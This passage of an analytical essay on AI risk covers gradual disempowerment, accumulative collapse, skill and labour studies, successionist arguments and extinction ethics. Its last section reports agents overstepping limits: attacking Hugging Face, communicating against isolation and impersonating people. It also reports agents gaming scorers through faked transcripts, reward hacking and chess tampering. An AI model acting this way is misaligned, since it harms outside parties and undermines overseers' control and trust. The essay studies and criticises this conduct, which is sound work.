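| Tax from company profits | $20 billion | $90 billion |
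| Loss if a strike wipes out a tenth of the tax from people | $8 billion | $1 billion |
| Loss if companies that pay a tenth of the profit tax move abroad | $2 billion | $9 billion |
| Later tax revenue from spending $1 billion on schools | $1.2 billion | $0.15 billion |

The last row assumes that schooling used to raise people's later pay enough to bring back $1.2 billion in tax. Once people pay only an eighth as much tax, the same schooling brings back $150 million. A finance minister who cared only about revenue would have built schools before the change and closed them after it. The minister would also worry much less about a strike and much more about an AI company threatening to leave.

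Voters could still elect a minister who valued schools for their own sake, but a government that lost an election might refuse to leave. Before automation, it would need many soldiers, police officers and clerks to cooperate, and plenty of them might refuse. With automated surveillance, weapons and office work, it would need far fewer people. By then most citizens might also live on a monthly state payment, which the government could threaten to stop.

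The example identifies a motive but does not show that governments will act on it. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one after oil made it rich. Many governments pay large pensions to people who no longer work, partly because pensioners vote. Elections can therefore protect people whose labour a government does not need. But all these governments still need the work and obedience of many other people, so these cases do not show how well elections would hold up if a government needed almost no one's work or obedience.

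Kulveit and colleagues expect that protecting people in one area may weaken them in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend less on the labour market but more on the government. If the government restricts AI-made propaganda, officials gain power over what voters hear. If voters get more direct control of the government, whoever shapes their opinions gains power too. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

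These remedies can still help. An income from a government that people can vote out is much better than no income. But each remedy relies on some other institution that still answers to people, so the remedies would work worst if the economy, culture and the state all became less responsive to people at the same time.

### Many small harms

Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that might run smoothly throughout, whereas Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes one that breaks down. Kasirzadeh calls the usual takeover stories "decisive" because a single abrupt event kills everyone or permanently cripples civilisation. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken a society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change is similar because no single emission matters much but the total does.

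Such a collapse depends on connections between systems. A small trading error can set off a chain of automated responses across financial markets, and the failure of one power station can overload others until the whole grid fails. Kasirzadeh applies the same reasoning to the economy, politics and the military, where trouble in one can spread to the others and then make the original trouble worse.

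Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm MISTER" scenario is set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that attack power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Surveillance is so widespread that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and far fewer new ones have appeared.

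A society might cope with any one of these problems, but together they could disable its usual defences. Suppose a pathogen escapes from one of those laboratories. Health officials announce a quarantine, but people cannot tell the real announcement from a dozen fakes, and after years of surveillance many would not trust it even if they could. People without jobs or savings cannot afford to stay at home. If an attack on the grid then cuts power to the hospitals, an outbreak that might have killed thousands could kill millions.

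Kasirzadeh hopes that this way of thinking can reconcile people who worry about extinction with people who worry about fraud, surveillance and discrimination. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, work on these everyday harms also reduces existential risk, even if nobody ever builds an ASI.

### What would make the loss permanent?

Fragility explains why a modest shock could bring a society down, but it does not explain why the survivors could never rebuild. People rebuilt their societies after plagues and world wars. Without a hostile ASI, something else would have to prevent them from rebuilding, such as automated weapons that nobody could switch off.

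Kulveit and colleagues explain permanence better, because in their scenario people lose the means they once used to reverse bad developments. Workers cannot strike if nobody employs them, and protesters have little chance against a government that can predict every protest. Switching the machines off could be suicidal once they ran the farms and the power grid and nobody remembered how to do that work by hand. A country that gave up AI alone might also fall behind its rivals in wealth and weapons. Past tyrannies fell partly because they needed people, so their fall is poor evidence that an automated tyranny would fall too.

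Neither process requires superintelligence. The harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario come from tools such as deepfakes and hacked devices. Gradual disempowerment requires much more capable AI, roughly AGI plus robots that can do physical work, because machines must be able to replace people in almost every role that gives humans leverage. As long as a government needs human electricians, nurses and soldiers, they have leverage because they can refuse to work for it.

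A superintelligence would probably speed up this loss of control, but banning superintelligence would not prevent it. Aligning each system with its user would not be enough either, because the users' own short-term interests cause the problem. A well-aligned assistant might warn a company that automation will impoverish its customers in twenty years, but the company would still have to match its rivals' prices this year.

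Tests of individual models would also tend to miss a gradual loss of control, because it depends on how millions of people use many models. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, separates sudden from gradual loss of control and notes that leading AI companies typically base their assessments on the sudden kind, along with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring gradual loss across society, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws.

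### Are workers losing their leverage?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites an estimate that AI could affect around 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. AI could do or help with some of the tasks in these jobs, but the jobs won't necessarily disappear. Adoption has been fast in some countries. In the United States, for example, the share of workers who use general-purpose AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025.

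So far, AI's effect on total employment has been hard to find. National studies from Denmark and the United States found no clear link between employment and either AI use or an occupation's exposure to AI. But some groups of workers did see changes. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Other research on freelancers found that demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%. In the United States, employment of younger workers in the most exposed occupations has declined since late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same occupations has held steady or grown. A British study found that companies highly exposed to AI had slowed their hiring, especially for junior posts.

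The findings about junior workers come from comparing trends, not from experiments. Higher interest rates could also explain them, because rates rose sharply in 2022, which discourages hiring, and companies often cut junior recruitment first. Comparing younger and older workers in the same occupation rules out some other explanations, but not this one. But these studies came before the much more capable AI agents of late 2026, so they cannot rule out a larger effect now.

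If labour's share of national income fell for a long time while governments came to rely on taxing AI companies, that would be much stronger evidence than job losses in one profession that gradual disempowerment had begun.

### Reliance, skills and company

More direct evidence that people lose skills when they rely on AI is still limited. Bengio and colleagues report a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by about 6% three months after they were given AI help with the task. This decline is consistent with the idea that unused skills fade, but the study was a before-and-after comparison, so changes in the mix of patients or the doctors' workload may also have contributed.

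Another study, with 666 participants, found that people who used AI tools more scored lower on a questionnaire about their own critical thinking. In the statistical analysis, "cognitive offloading", the habit of leaving mental work to someone or something else, helped explain the link. The study cannot show which came first. People who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. The questionnaire also measured how people rate their thinking rather than how well they think.

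Experiments provide better evidence about cause. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 participants checked labels that an AI had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra effort. Participants who viewed AI favourably were also less likely to correct wrong labels, but this is only a correlation because researchers cannot assign attitudes at random. In another study, people wrote with a chatbot, and both their text and their opinions moved towards the views it suggested. If millions of people wrote with the same few chatbots, their opinions might move in the same direction, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear for culture.

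People also turn to AI for company. According to OpenAI figures that Bengio and colleagues cite, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which would be about a million of its 700 million weekly users. Some studies of companion apps associate heavy use with more loneliness, while others find that chatbots reduce loneliness or make no measurable difference.

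In the largest recent survey, the polling company Gallup questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 online in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship highly, but only 12% of those in Poland did.

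In a Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier on average. Gallup's researchers warned that the survey cannot determine whether lonely people turn to AI, AI makes people lonely, or something else explains both. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so the survey does not show that young people as a whole have replaced their friends with AI.

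In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Most were not looking for company from AI, and 84.4% said they used it most often for productivity. The people who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, *p* = 0.03), met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they went back to AI (β = −0.16, *p* = 0.02).

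A *p*-value of 0.03 means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about three times in a hundred. Participants also knew how long they had to go without AI, which may have affected their answers. They explained that without AI, they asked other people for help with things they would otherwise have left to it. Needing help brought them into contact with others, much as employers' and governments' need for workers has given ordinary people influence.

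The experiment also suggests that individuals can undo at least some of the change within two weeks. A hospital that no longer trains doctors to find tumours without AI would need years to recover, and an economy without people who can run it would need even longer. The studies therefore support the early steps of the gradual disempowerment argument much better than its claim that the disempowerment would be permanent. They also do not show whether permanently losing such skills and ties would destroy something essential to being human.

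### Would people let it happen?

People may fight AI rather than simply adapt to it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues largely leave this out. In both, feedback only makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe with little opposition.

History gives reasons to expect opposition. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to protest against power looms, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI, and other opponents have gone on hunger strike or tried to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data. Jedlička expects resistance to grow, partly because AI now threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Psychologists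 have also found that people often try to win back a freedom they feel is being taken away.

Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would spread evenly across the world, because countries would respond differently. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States and might absorb job losses more easily, while China's government can control how companies deploy AI.

Resistance might even begin before the technology exists. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that people cause because they expect superhuman AI, whether or not it ever arrives. Similarly, customers who wrongly believe that a bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. By contrast, if enough people believed a forecast that AI would disempower them, they might force governments to restrict AI and so make the forecast false.

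The critique is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about revolt, beyond suggesting that AI-assisted security forces could predict and suppress it. But they do ask whether people would notice the danger and organise against it, and they explain how protective measures might backfire. They also propose reforms, including taxes on AI revenue, human oversight of critical decisions, and AI delegates that would argue for people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it.

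Jedlička's historical cases show that people resist, but they don't show that resistance succeeds. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because studios needed their scripts, and a strike would have cost the studios much less if AI could have written equally good ones. These protests took place when employers still needed workers, and Kulveit and colleagues warn about the loss of that need.

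Conflict would not necessarily slow AI down. A government that faced riots might buy more surveillance, and two countries close to war might automate their armies faster. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that people might lose power for a long time, much as the gradual scenarios describe, before unrest interrupted the process. The critique makes a smooth, uniform slide seem less likely, but it gives no way to estimate how often the alternatives would end well.

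Whether people kept control would depend largely on when they resisted. Judging by employment figures so far, most workers still have the leverage that made past strikes and reforms effective. The danger would be greatest if wages kept rising while AI took over their work, because workers might then see little reason to resist until they had lost that leverage.

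## What is the human essence said to be at risk, and would replacing it be a loss?

People who fear that an ASI would replace what makes us human must mean more than the loss of a job, a skill or a vote, since a person can lose any of these and still be human. They may mean our biological species, capacities such as reason and autonomy, a way of living with others, or a special moral status. An ASI would threaten each of these in a different way, and it could outperform people at everything without necessarily destroying any of them.

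### Four things that might make people human

Biologically, people are human because they belong to the species *Homo sapiens*. A program that beats every chess grandmaster doesn't change anyone's biology. To replace the species, an ASI would have to kill people, persuade them to stop having children, or change their bodies so much that their descendants were no longer *Homo sapiens*. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) thought a person could probably survive having every part of the body and brain replaced with something better.

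The political theorist Francis Fukuyama feared changes of this kind. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he defined human nature as the behaviour and characteristics typical of the species because of its genes, and argued that equal rights rest on it. If biotechnology gave some people far greater abilities than others, they might stop treating one another as equals. But species membership alone does not explain why replacement would be a loss, since skin cells in a laboratory dish also have human DNA and nobody mourns them. Fukuyama thought human dignity came from the way reason, language, emotion and social life combine in one being.

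If people are special because they are the best reasoners on Earth, an ASI would end that as soon as it existed. But its arrival might change nothing if being able to reason at all is what makes them special, just as people still lift weights even though forklifts can lift more than any athlete.

Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) describes a "crisis for humanism" among people who expect machines to do better than humans at everything from industry to philosophy. Because humanism put human value and agency at the foundation of philosophy, these people wonder what would be left for humanity. Their worry assumes that value depends on rank, but people don't usually treat one another that way, and parents don't need a child to be the most capable in order to love them.

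An ASI could erode the capacities themselves only by keeping people from using or developing them. It would not need force if people found it easier to hand over every decision than to make their own.

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas examined a related danger in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001). If parents chose their daughter's genes to make her a musician, she might not see herself as the sole author of her life, because somebody else's plan would be built into her body. Ordinary upbringing shapes children too, but Habermas pointed out that a child can later argue with her parents about the piano lessons, whereas she cannot argue with her genes. An AI tutor that shaped a child's wishes from birth would be more like an upbringing than a genetic change, unless it did so too subtly for her ever to notice and object.

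Being outperformed could also harm people by changing how they see themselves. Günther Anders, a philosopher who fled Nazi Germany, described in *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956) how a friend at an exhibition of machines hid his hands behind his back, as if ashamed of such clumsy tools. Anders called this "Promethean shame", the shame of having been born rather than manufactured. The friend had started to judge himself by a standard suited to machines, though he had lost nothing to them.

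Hannah Arendt looked for what is distinctively human in the relations between people. *The Human Condition* (1958) distinguishes labour, which keeps the body alive, work, which makes lasting things, and action, in which people begin something new together by speaking and acting in public. Arendt expected automation to free people from labour, but feared that a society of labourers would no longer know what to do with that freedom. An ASI could take over nearly all labour and work without replacing action. It would threaten action if it settled every public question itself, however well, because people would have nothing left to decide together.

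The Catholic Church also regards relationships as part of what a person is. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence that Pope Francis approved, describes human intelligence as embodied and social. People learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset, and from one another. A child who gets used to chatbots may come to see a teacher as a dispenser of information rather than a mentor. An ASI could cause this loss just by being more convenient than a human friend or teacher, even if it were no better.

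The Vatican adds that no AI can feel empathy, because emotions involve the whole person and the body is central to them. This claim about consciousness is disputed, but the argument about relationships does not depend on it. If a man stops seeing his brother because a chatbot is easier company, the brothers have lost something whether or not the chatbot feels anything.

Special moral status is the hardest of the four for a machine to destroy. In the Vatican's view, people have dignity because God created them in his image, not because of their skills, so an unborn child, an unconscious patient and a frail old person all have it in full. On this view, no machine could take it away, even by outperforming people. But an ASI could lead people to ignore it. The Vatican warns against valuing people for the work they can do, a habit that would become far more dangerous if machines did all of it.

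The Vatican also warns of idolatry, saying that people who turn to AI as a being greater than themselves would be worshipping something they had made and would become enslaved to it. *Antiqua et Nova* says existential risk should be taken seriously, but that the more immediate concern is malicious people misusing AI.

Later Church teaching is more direct about replacement. Cardinal Fernandez (2026), presenting a papal encyclical that May, quoted its conclusion that humanity, "magnificent and wounded", must not be "replaced or surpassed". As evidence, the encyclical points to the lives of famous figures such as Marie Curie and Mother Teresa, and of parents, nurses, doctors and volunteers, whom it honours as martyrs of everyday life.

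For someone who doesn't believe in God, the religious argument can't establish that humans have a unique status. The Vatican also holds that even a future AGI that seemed truly intelligent would only be performing functions, so nothing a machine did could count as evidence against its view. But the idea that worth does not depend on performance doesn't require religious belief, and human rights law already protects people who cannot work or reason.

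### Have people always changed with their tools?

Biologists have mostly given up the idea that a species has a fixed essence, because its members vary and no sharp line separates it from its ancestors. Human ways of life have changed even faster than human bodies. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who warned that writing would weaken people's memories. The king was partly right, since few people now know a long epic by heart, but hardly anyone would give up writing to get that skill back. Warnings that AI will destroy the human essence may look just as misplaced in a few centuries.

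Arendt did not believe in a fixed essence either. She imagined people who emigrated to another planet and lived entirely among things they had made. They would still be human, and one could say only that their conditions shaped their "nature". Even the Church leaves room for change. *Quo vadis, humanitas* (2026), by the Vatican's International Theological Commission, calls personal identity both a gift and a task, so people still have to become themselves.

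The complaint can be made without the word "essence". People now have valuable capacities, such as making up their own minds and caring for a sick parent, and an ASI might cause people to lose them. We can judge such losses as we would judge the effect of writing on memory, by asking what people gave up, what they gained and whether they could go back. Anyone who reads can still memorise a poem, but people who had never learned to choose for themselves might not even be able to want that ability back.

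In this form, the complaint is easier to defend but more modest. Its defenders have to argue for one capacity at a time, and a large enough gain could outweigh a loss. They also have to explain why the capacities should belong to human beings. If reason, creativity and love are what matter, a machine with more of all three might be better than people.

### The case for a successor

Some AI researchers draw that conclusion, a view its critics call successionism. Moravec suggests that intelligent robots could be seen either as humanity's "worthy successor" or as humanity itself in a new form. In his timetable, robots learn to reason like people between 2030 and 2040, and people then retire. Taxes on robot companies pay everyone a pension, while governments gradually lower the retirement age towards birth. Robots have no vote, and the companies' software contains laws that make them want to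 obey.

Anyone may become a machine of unlimited power, but they must give up legal status as a human being, including the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return, they get enough money to settle in space.

Moravec's description of space makes this gentle-sounding succession look fragile. There, former people and orphaned companies redesign themselves with no voters to direct them, and the built-in laws matter less and less. An entity that falls behind its neighbours is likely to be eaten, and its matter and energy reused. Moravec hopes that immortal machines would behave decently because a good reputation would be very useful to them. But they would have little need for a good reputation among pensioners who had nothing to trade. Kulveit and colleagues warn about this kind of dependence.

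In a 1995 interview with Wired magazine, recorded in an Elon University entry, Moravec said he expected robots to displace people as the dominant form of life. The prospect did not trouble him, and he added that robots were much more likely than our biological children to resurrect us.

Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, thinks some kind of succession is bound to happen. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave a four-step argument:

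1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that either AI or people enhanced by AI will take over. Patel accepted all four steps of the argument, but the first and last are open to doubt. The first is doubtful because countries held back from human cloning without a common government, and the last because countries seldom put their cleverest people in charge. The argument also shows at most that succession will happen, not that it would be good. People sensibly try to delay death even though it is certain.

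Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming it: people have wanted to understand intelligence for thousands of years, and AI would begin a new age of the universe. Plants, animals and people reproduce without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds could understand their own design and improve it. In *The future of AI*, Sutton says people should embrace this step with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He told Patel that people could choose to see AIs as their offspring and celebrate the AIs' achievements.

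Patel answered that the Nazis were human too, and that if people knew the next generation would be Nazis, kinship would be no reason to hand over power to them. He preferred to treat AI as good parents treat their children, making sure they grow up honest and refuse to do harm, without planning their lives. When Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach, Patel said that people educate their children without agreeing on all of morality.

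Sutton draws a different lesson from the comparison with children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal essay in which Sutton asks whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. Parents would not want one, but they may defend themselves if a grown child tries to kill them. When asked in the essay about being at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, Sutton replied that there was nothing "sacred about human DNA". That may be true, but wiping out humanity would kill people, who are more than their DNA.

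Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people. But Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that people should not resist. These statements are hard to reconcile, because if succession has to be voluntary, people must be free to refuse it.

Moravec and Sutton disagree about what people would owe such machines. Moravec saw few problems in keeping even very superior robots in bondage, since engineers could build them to enjoy it. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton considers it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. If the machines are conscious, Habermas's worry about designed children applies even more strongly to them, because their makers would have chosen their desires as well as their talents. It might be wrong to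 create such beings only to serve people, but that is as much a reason not to create them as it is to let them replace people.

### Objections to succession

In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio objects to succession as reckless, accusing Sutton and Google co-founder Larry Page of wanting to play dice with humanity's future. He would make it a crime to try to build AI systems that could overpower people and are designed to have their own self-interest. Succession could not be undone if the machines turned out to be cruel or to feel nothing at all.

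Others deny that people must choose between stagnation and succession. The Vox article *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes an invitation-only symposium in New York about creating a "worthy successor". Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI could simply be a tool that helps people flourish. The organiser replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson. Anthony Aguirre's proposal not to build AGI develops a similar idea.

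*Alignment and Succession*, an essay on LessWrong, makes the more personal argument that people may protect themselves and their descendants without proving that the universe is better with them in it. A family does not have to leave its house because someone shows that another family would enjoy it more. One reader objected that the founders of AI companies could defend their businesses the same way. But a right to protect what is yours doesn't include a right to endanger everyone else, so the argument supports the people at risk more than it supports the companies.

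In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, considers why successionism spreads. He suggests that AI progress and its risks are painful to think about, especially for people who build AI and want to be on the right side of history. Successionism relieves that discomfort by calling humanity's replacement heroic or inevitable, so it can spread whether or not it is true.

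One commenter on the post pointed out that such an explanation can be turned against almost any belief. Some people may worry about AI catastrophe because they enjoy feeling that they know a terrible secret, but that does not make them wrong. Kulveit answered that ethics and long-range forecasting are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for nearly any position, and that almost no philosophers endorse these forms of successionism. This is a good reason to be suspicious of successionist arguments, but critics still have to answer them.

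### Would it be bad if a superintelligence ended humanity?

In 2025 the philosopher Émile Torres set out how three schools of thought would answer this question. Torres is sceptical that ASI will kill everyone, but asks what would be bad about it if it did. The answer depends on the distinction between *going* extinct, an event that people experience, and *being* extinct, the state of the world afterwards. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it made people suffer or die early.

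On an **equivalence view**, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves, and an empty world harms nobody because nobody is there to be harmed. Torres broadly holds this view and still considers a violent extinction unimaginably terrible. It would kill more than eight billion people, and the last of them could not take comfort in knowing that others would live on.

On a **further-loss view**, the absence of people afterwards is also bad. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that the difference between a disaster that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and the 99% disaster, because only the total disaster eliminates humanity's whole future. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that this future could contain 500 trillion lives, assuming that humanity lasts another ten million years, with about five billion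 people in each generation and a lifespan of a hundred years. Other further-loss theorists care less about numbers than about things that depend on people, such as friendship, music, jokes and unfinished science.

**Pro-extinctionists** hold that it would be better if there were no people. David Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even when nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. He concludes that never existing is always better. Oddly, this implies that a life of ninety happy years with a single headache would not be worth starting. Other pro-extinctionists cite the actual amount of misery in the world or the damage people do to other species.

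Most pro-extinctionists reject killing and want people to stop having children instead. The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back* reviews a book by the critic Adam Kirsch, who sees radical environmentalists and transhumanists converging in a "revolt against humanity". But the two groups want different replacements for humanity, and an environmentalist who would like forests to take over the cities has no reason to prefer data centres.

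Torres also warns that people who want to prevent "human extinction" may not all want the same thing. Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. By that definition, an ASI could kill every member of *Homo sapiens* and humanity would survive, because the ASI would count as part of it. Hecker (2018), in *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, criticises existential risk research for treating the future as a technological optimisation problem and neglecting older debates about human value and agency, including those of Arendt and Anders. Bostrom's definition illustrates the criticism, since it includes neither human value nor human agency.

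### A painless end, with flourishing machines

Suppose an ASI gives everyone a comfortable life and honestly presents the arguments against having children. Everyone is convinced, the last person dies peacefully about 120 years later, and a civilisation of flourishing machines carries on. Torres focuses on machines that would have no moral value of their own, but the three positions have implications for this case too.

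An equivalence theorist would find nothing bad in it, provided that people chose freely and the last generation was not lonely or afraid. The theorist would object if the ASI manipulated people into agreeing, because their choice would not really be voluntary. The theorist would also object if the ASI killed everyone painlessly in their sleep. If people had another 40 years to live on average, eight billion of them would lose 320 billion years of life. Only someone who agrees with the Greek philosopher Epicurus that death does not harm the person who dies could call that harmless. In each version, the machines' flourishing does not make up for harm to people.

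Pro-extinctionists would be glad that human suffering had ended without violence, but they might not welcome the machines. If the machines can feel pain, Benatar's argument counts against creating them too. An environmentalist would want to know how much land the machines used. Someone who objected to human life only because it contains so much misery could accept the machines if they flourished.

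Further-loss theorists would disagree among themselves. Those who want as much happiness as possible would consider the replacement a great improvement, because a trillion machines, each as happy as a person, would have 125 times the happiness of eight billion people. Those who value moral agency or science might also see no loss if the machines could tell right from wrong and continued the research. But anyone who values human friendships, families and traditions for their own sake would see a loss that no number of machines could make up for. Anders thought that the dead would die a second time if nobody remained to remember them. Machines could keep every diary and photograph, but they could not remember a woman the way her granddaughter does.

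The comparison of totals also assumes that the machines feel something. If they only acted happy, the total after the last human death would be zero, and on this view the painless end would be one of the worst things that could happen. Moravec and Sutton would therefore need a reliable test for machine consciousness before anyone acted on their hopes, because if the test was wrong, there might be nobody left to notice the mistake.

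## What does the behaviour of present AI systems show?

Researchers can use present AI systems to test two of MIRI's four premises: that an ASI would pursue goals, and that current training methods would probably give it the wrong ones. Companies already use those methods to train agents that work for days, and researchers can check whether the agents keep pursuing an aim and whether it is the one their developers intended. Researchers mostly cannot test the other two premises. People will learn how far capability can rise only as it rises, and no safe experiment could show whether a hostile ASI would win.

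Researchers can partly test instrumental convergence by checking whether an agent gathers resources or resists shutdown when that would help with its task. No present agent can do either on the scale of the π machine, so researchers cannot yet test whether one would.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets were impossible to break into that way, which they had not intended.

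OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and reached some of its private records. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had switched off that model's usual safeguards against hacking for the test.

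The agents were mostly trying to pass the test. METR examined 100 that joined in the busiest hour and found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer, the program that would mark their work. About 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records of other attempts. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden data without fully breaking in, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail them, so they attacked another company to get around that check. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have passed with what they already had.

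Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism. The word does suggest a rebellion, whereas these agents were pursuing a high score on the task OpenAI had set them. But MIRI's third premise requires only that training produce systems that pursue something other than what their developers wanted, whether or not they rebel. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill under fixed rules.

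Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher because that would be manipulation. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but found none that did. GPT-4o's sensible answers to Thorstad about curing cancer look less reassuring because these agents also recognised the limits and mostly ignored them.

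The attack only partly fits instrumental convergence. Of the 100 agents, 66 showed an interest in shared infrastructure or login credentials, which are useful for almost any aim. But agents also volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, because the results would help the others. One concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." That agrees with Gallow's finding that rationality creates no general bias towards survival. This is little comfort, because a large group whose members sacrifice themselves for the project could be harder to stop than one machine that protects itself.

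Carlsmith expected weaker systems to misbehave clumsily while people could still correct them, and these agents were clumsy. Their heavy traffic caused an outage on 4 July, which led OpenAI to investigate, fix one weakness and wipe an earlier message board. OpenAI approved new tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were communicating again. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

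Much about the incident remains uncertain. METR did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse, or their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. An OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which may explain part of the behaviour. A large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment on 12 July. The cause is unknown, and so is what else they would have done if they had kept running.

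The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it lied. At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked, apparently as small tests of how to fool the scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people, but this finding depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to trace such behaviour to particular training runs, which could take months.

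Agents have misbehaved in other tests too. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents took unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation, and Moody adds that they invented human identities. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes agents that impersonated its staff during another company's alignment evaluation in October 2026 but reached no private data.

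Ordinary users also report many failures. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified reports. A language model rated 79% of them negligible or minor and 121 severe. People seldom post about an agent that did its job, so the collection cannot show how often agents fail.

### What experiments add

Experiments can separate causes that occur together in an incident. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. "Reward hacking" means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated before they had seen anyone else's work. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

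Cheating spread even after an AI reviewer had rejected it, with 34% of agents still cheating. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no shared record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. One agent's discovery of a cheat could therefore plausibly lead hundreds of others to cheat, as seems to have happened in July. The 33% is hard to interpret because an agent might take Vaid's instruction about visible tests as permission, but that does not explain the gap between 70% and 32%.

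*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which the non-profit Palisade Research told models to beat Stockfish at chess. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly, and it tampered with the game in 88% of its runs. The older o1-preview tried to tamper in 36% of 123 runs. According to Ward, nothing malfunctioned. The models pursued their objective by a route nobody had meant to leave open. A person told to win an unwinnable game might also suspect that the task was to find a solution outside normal play.

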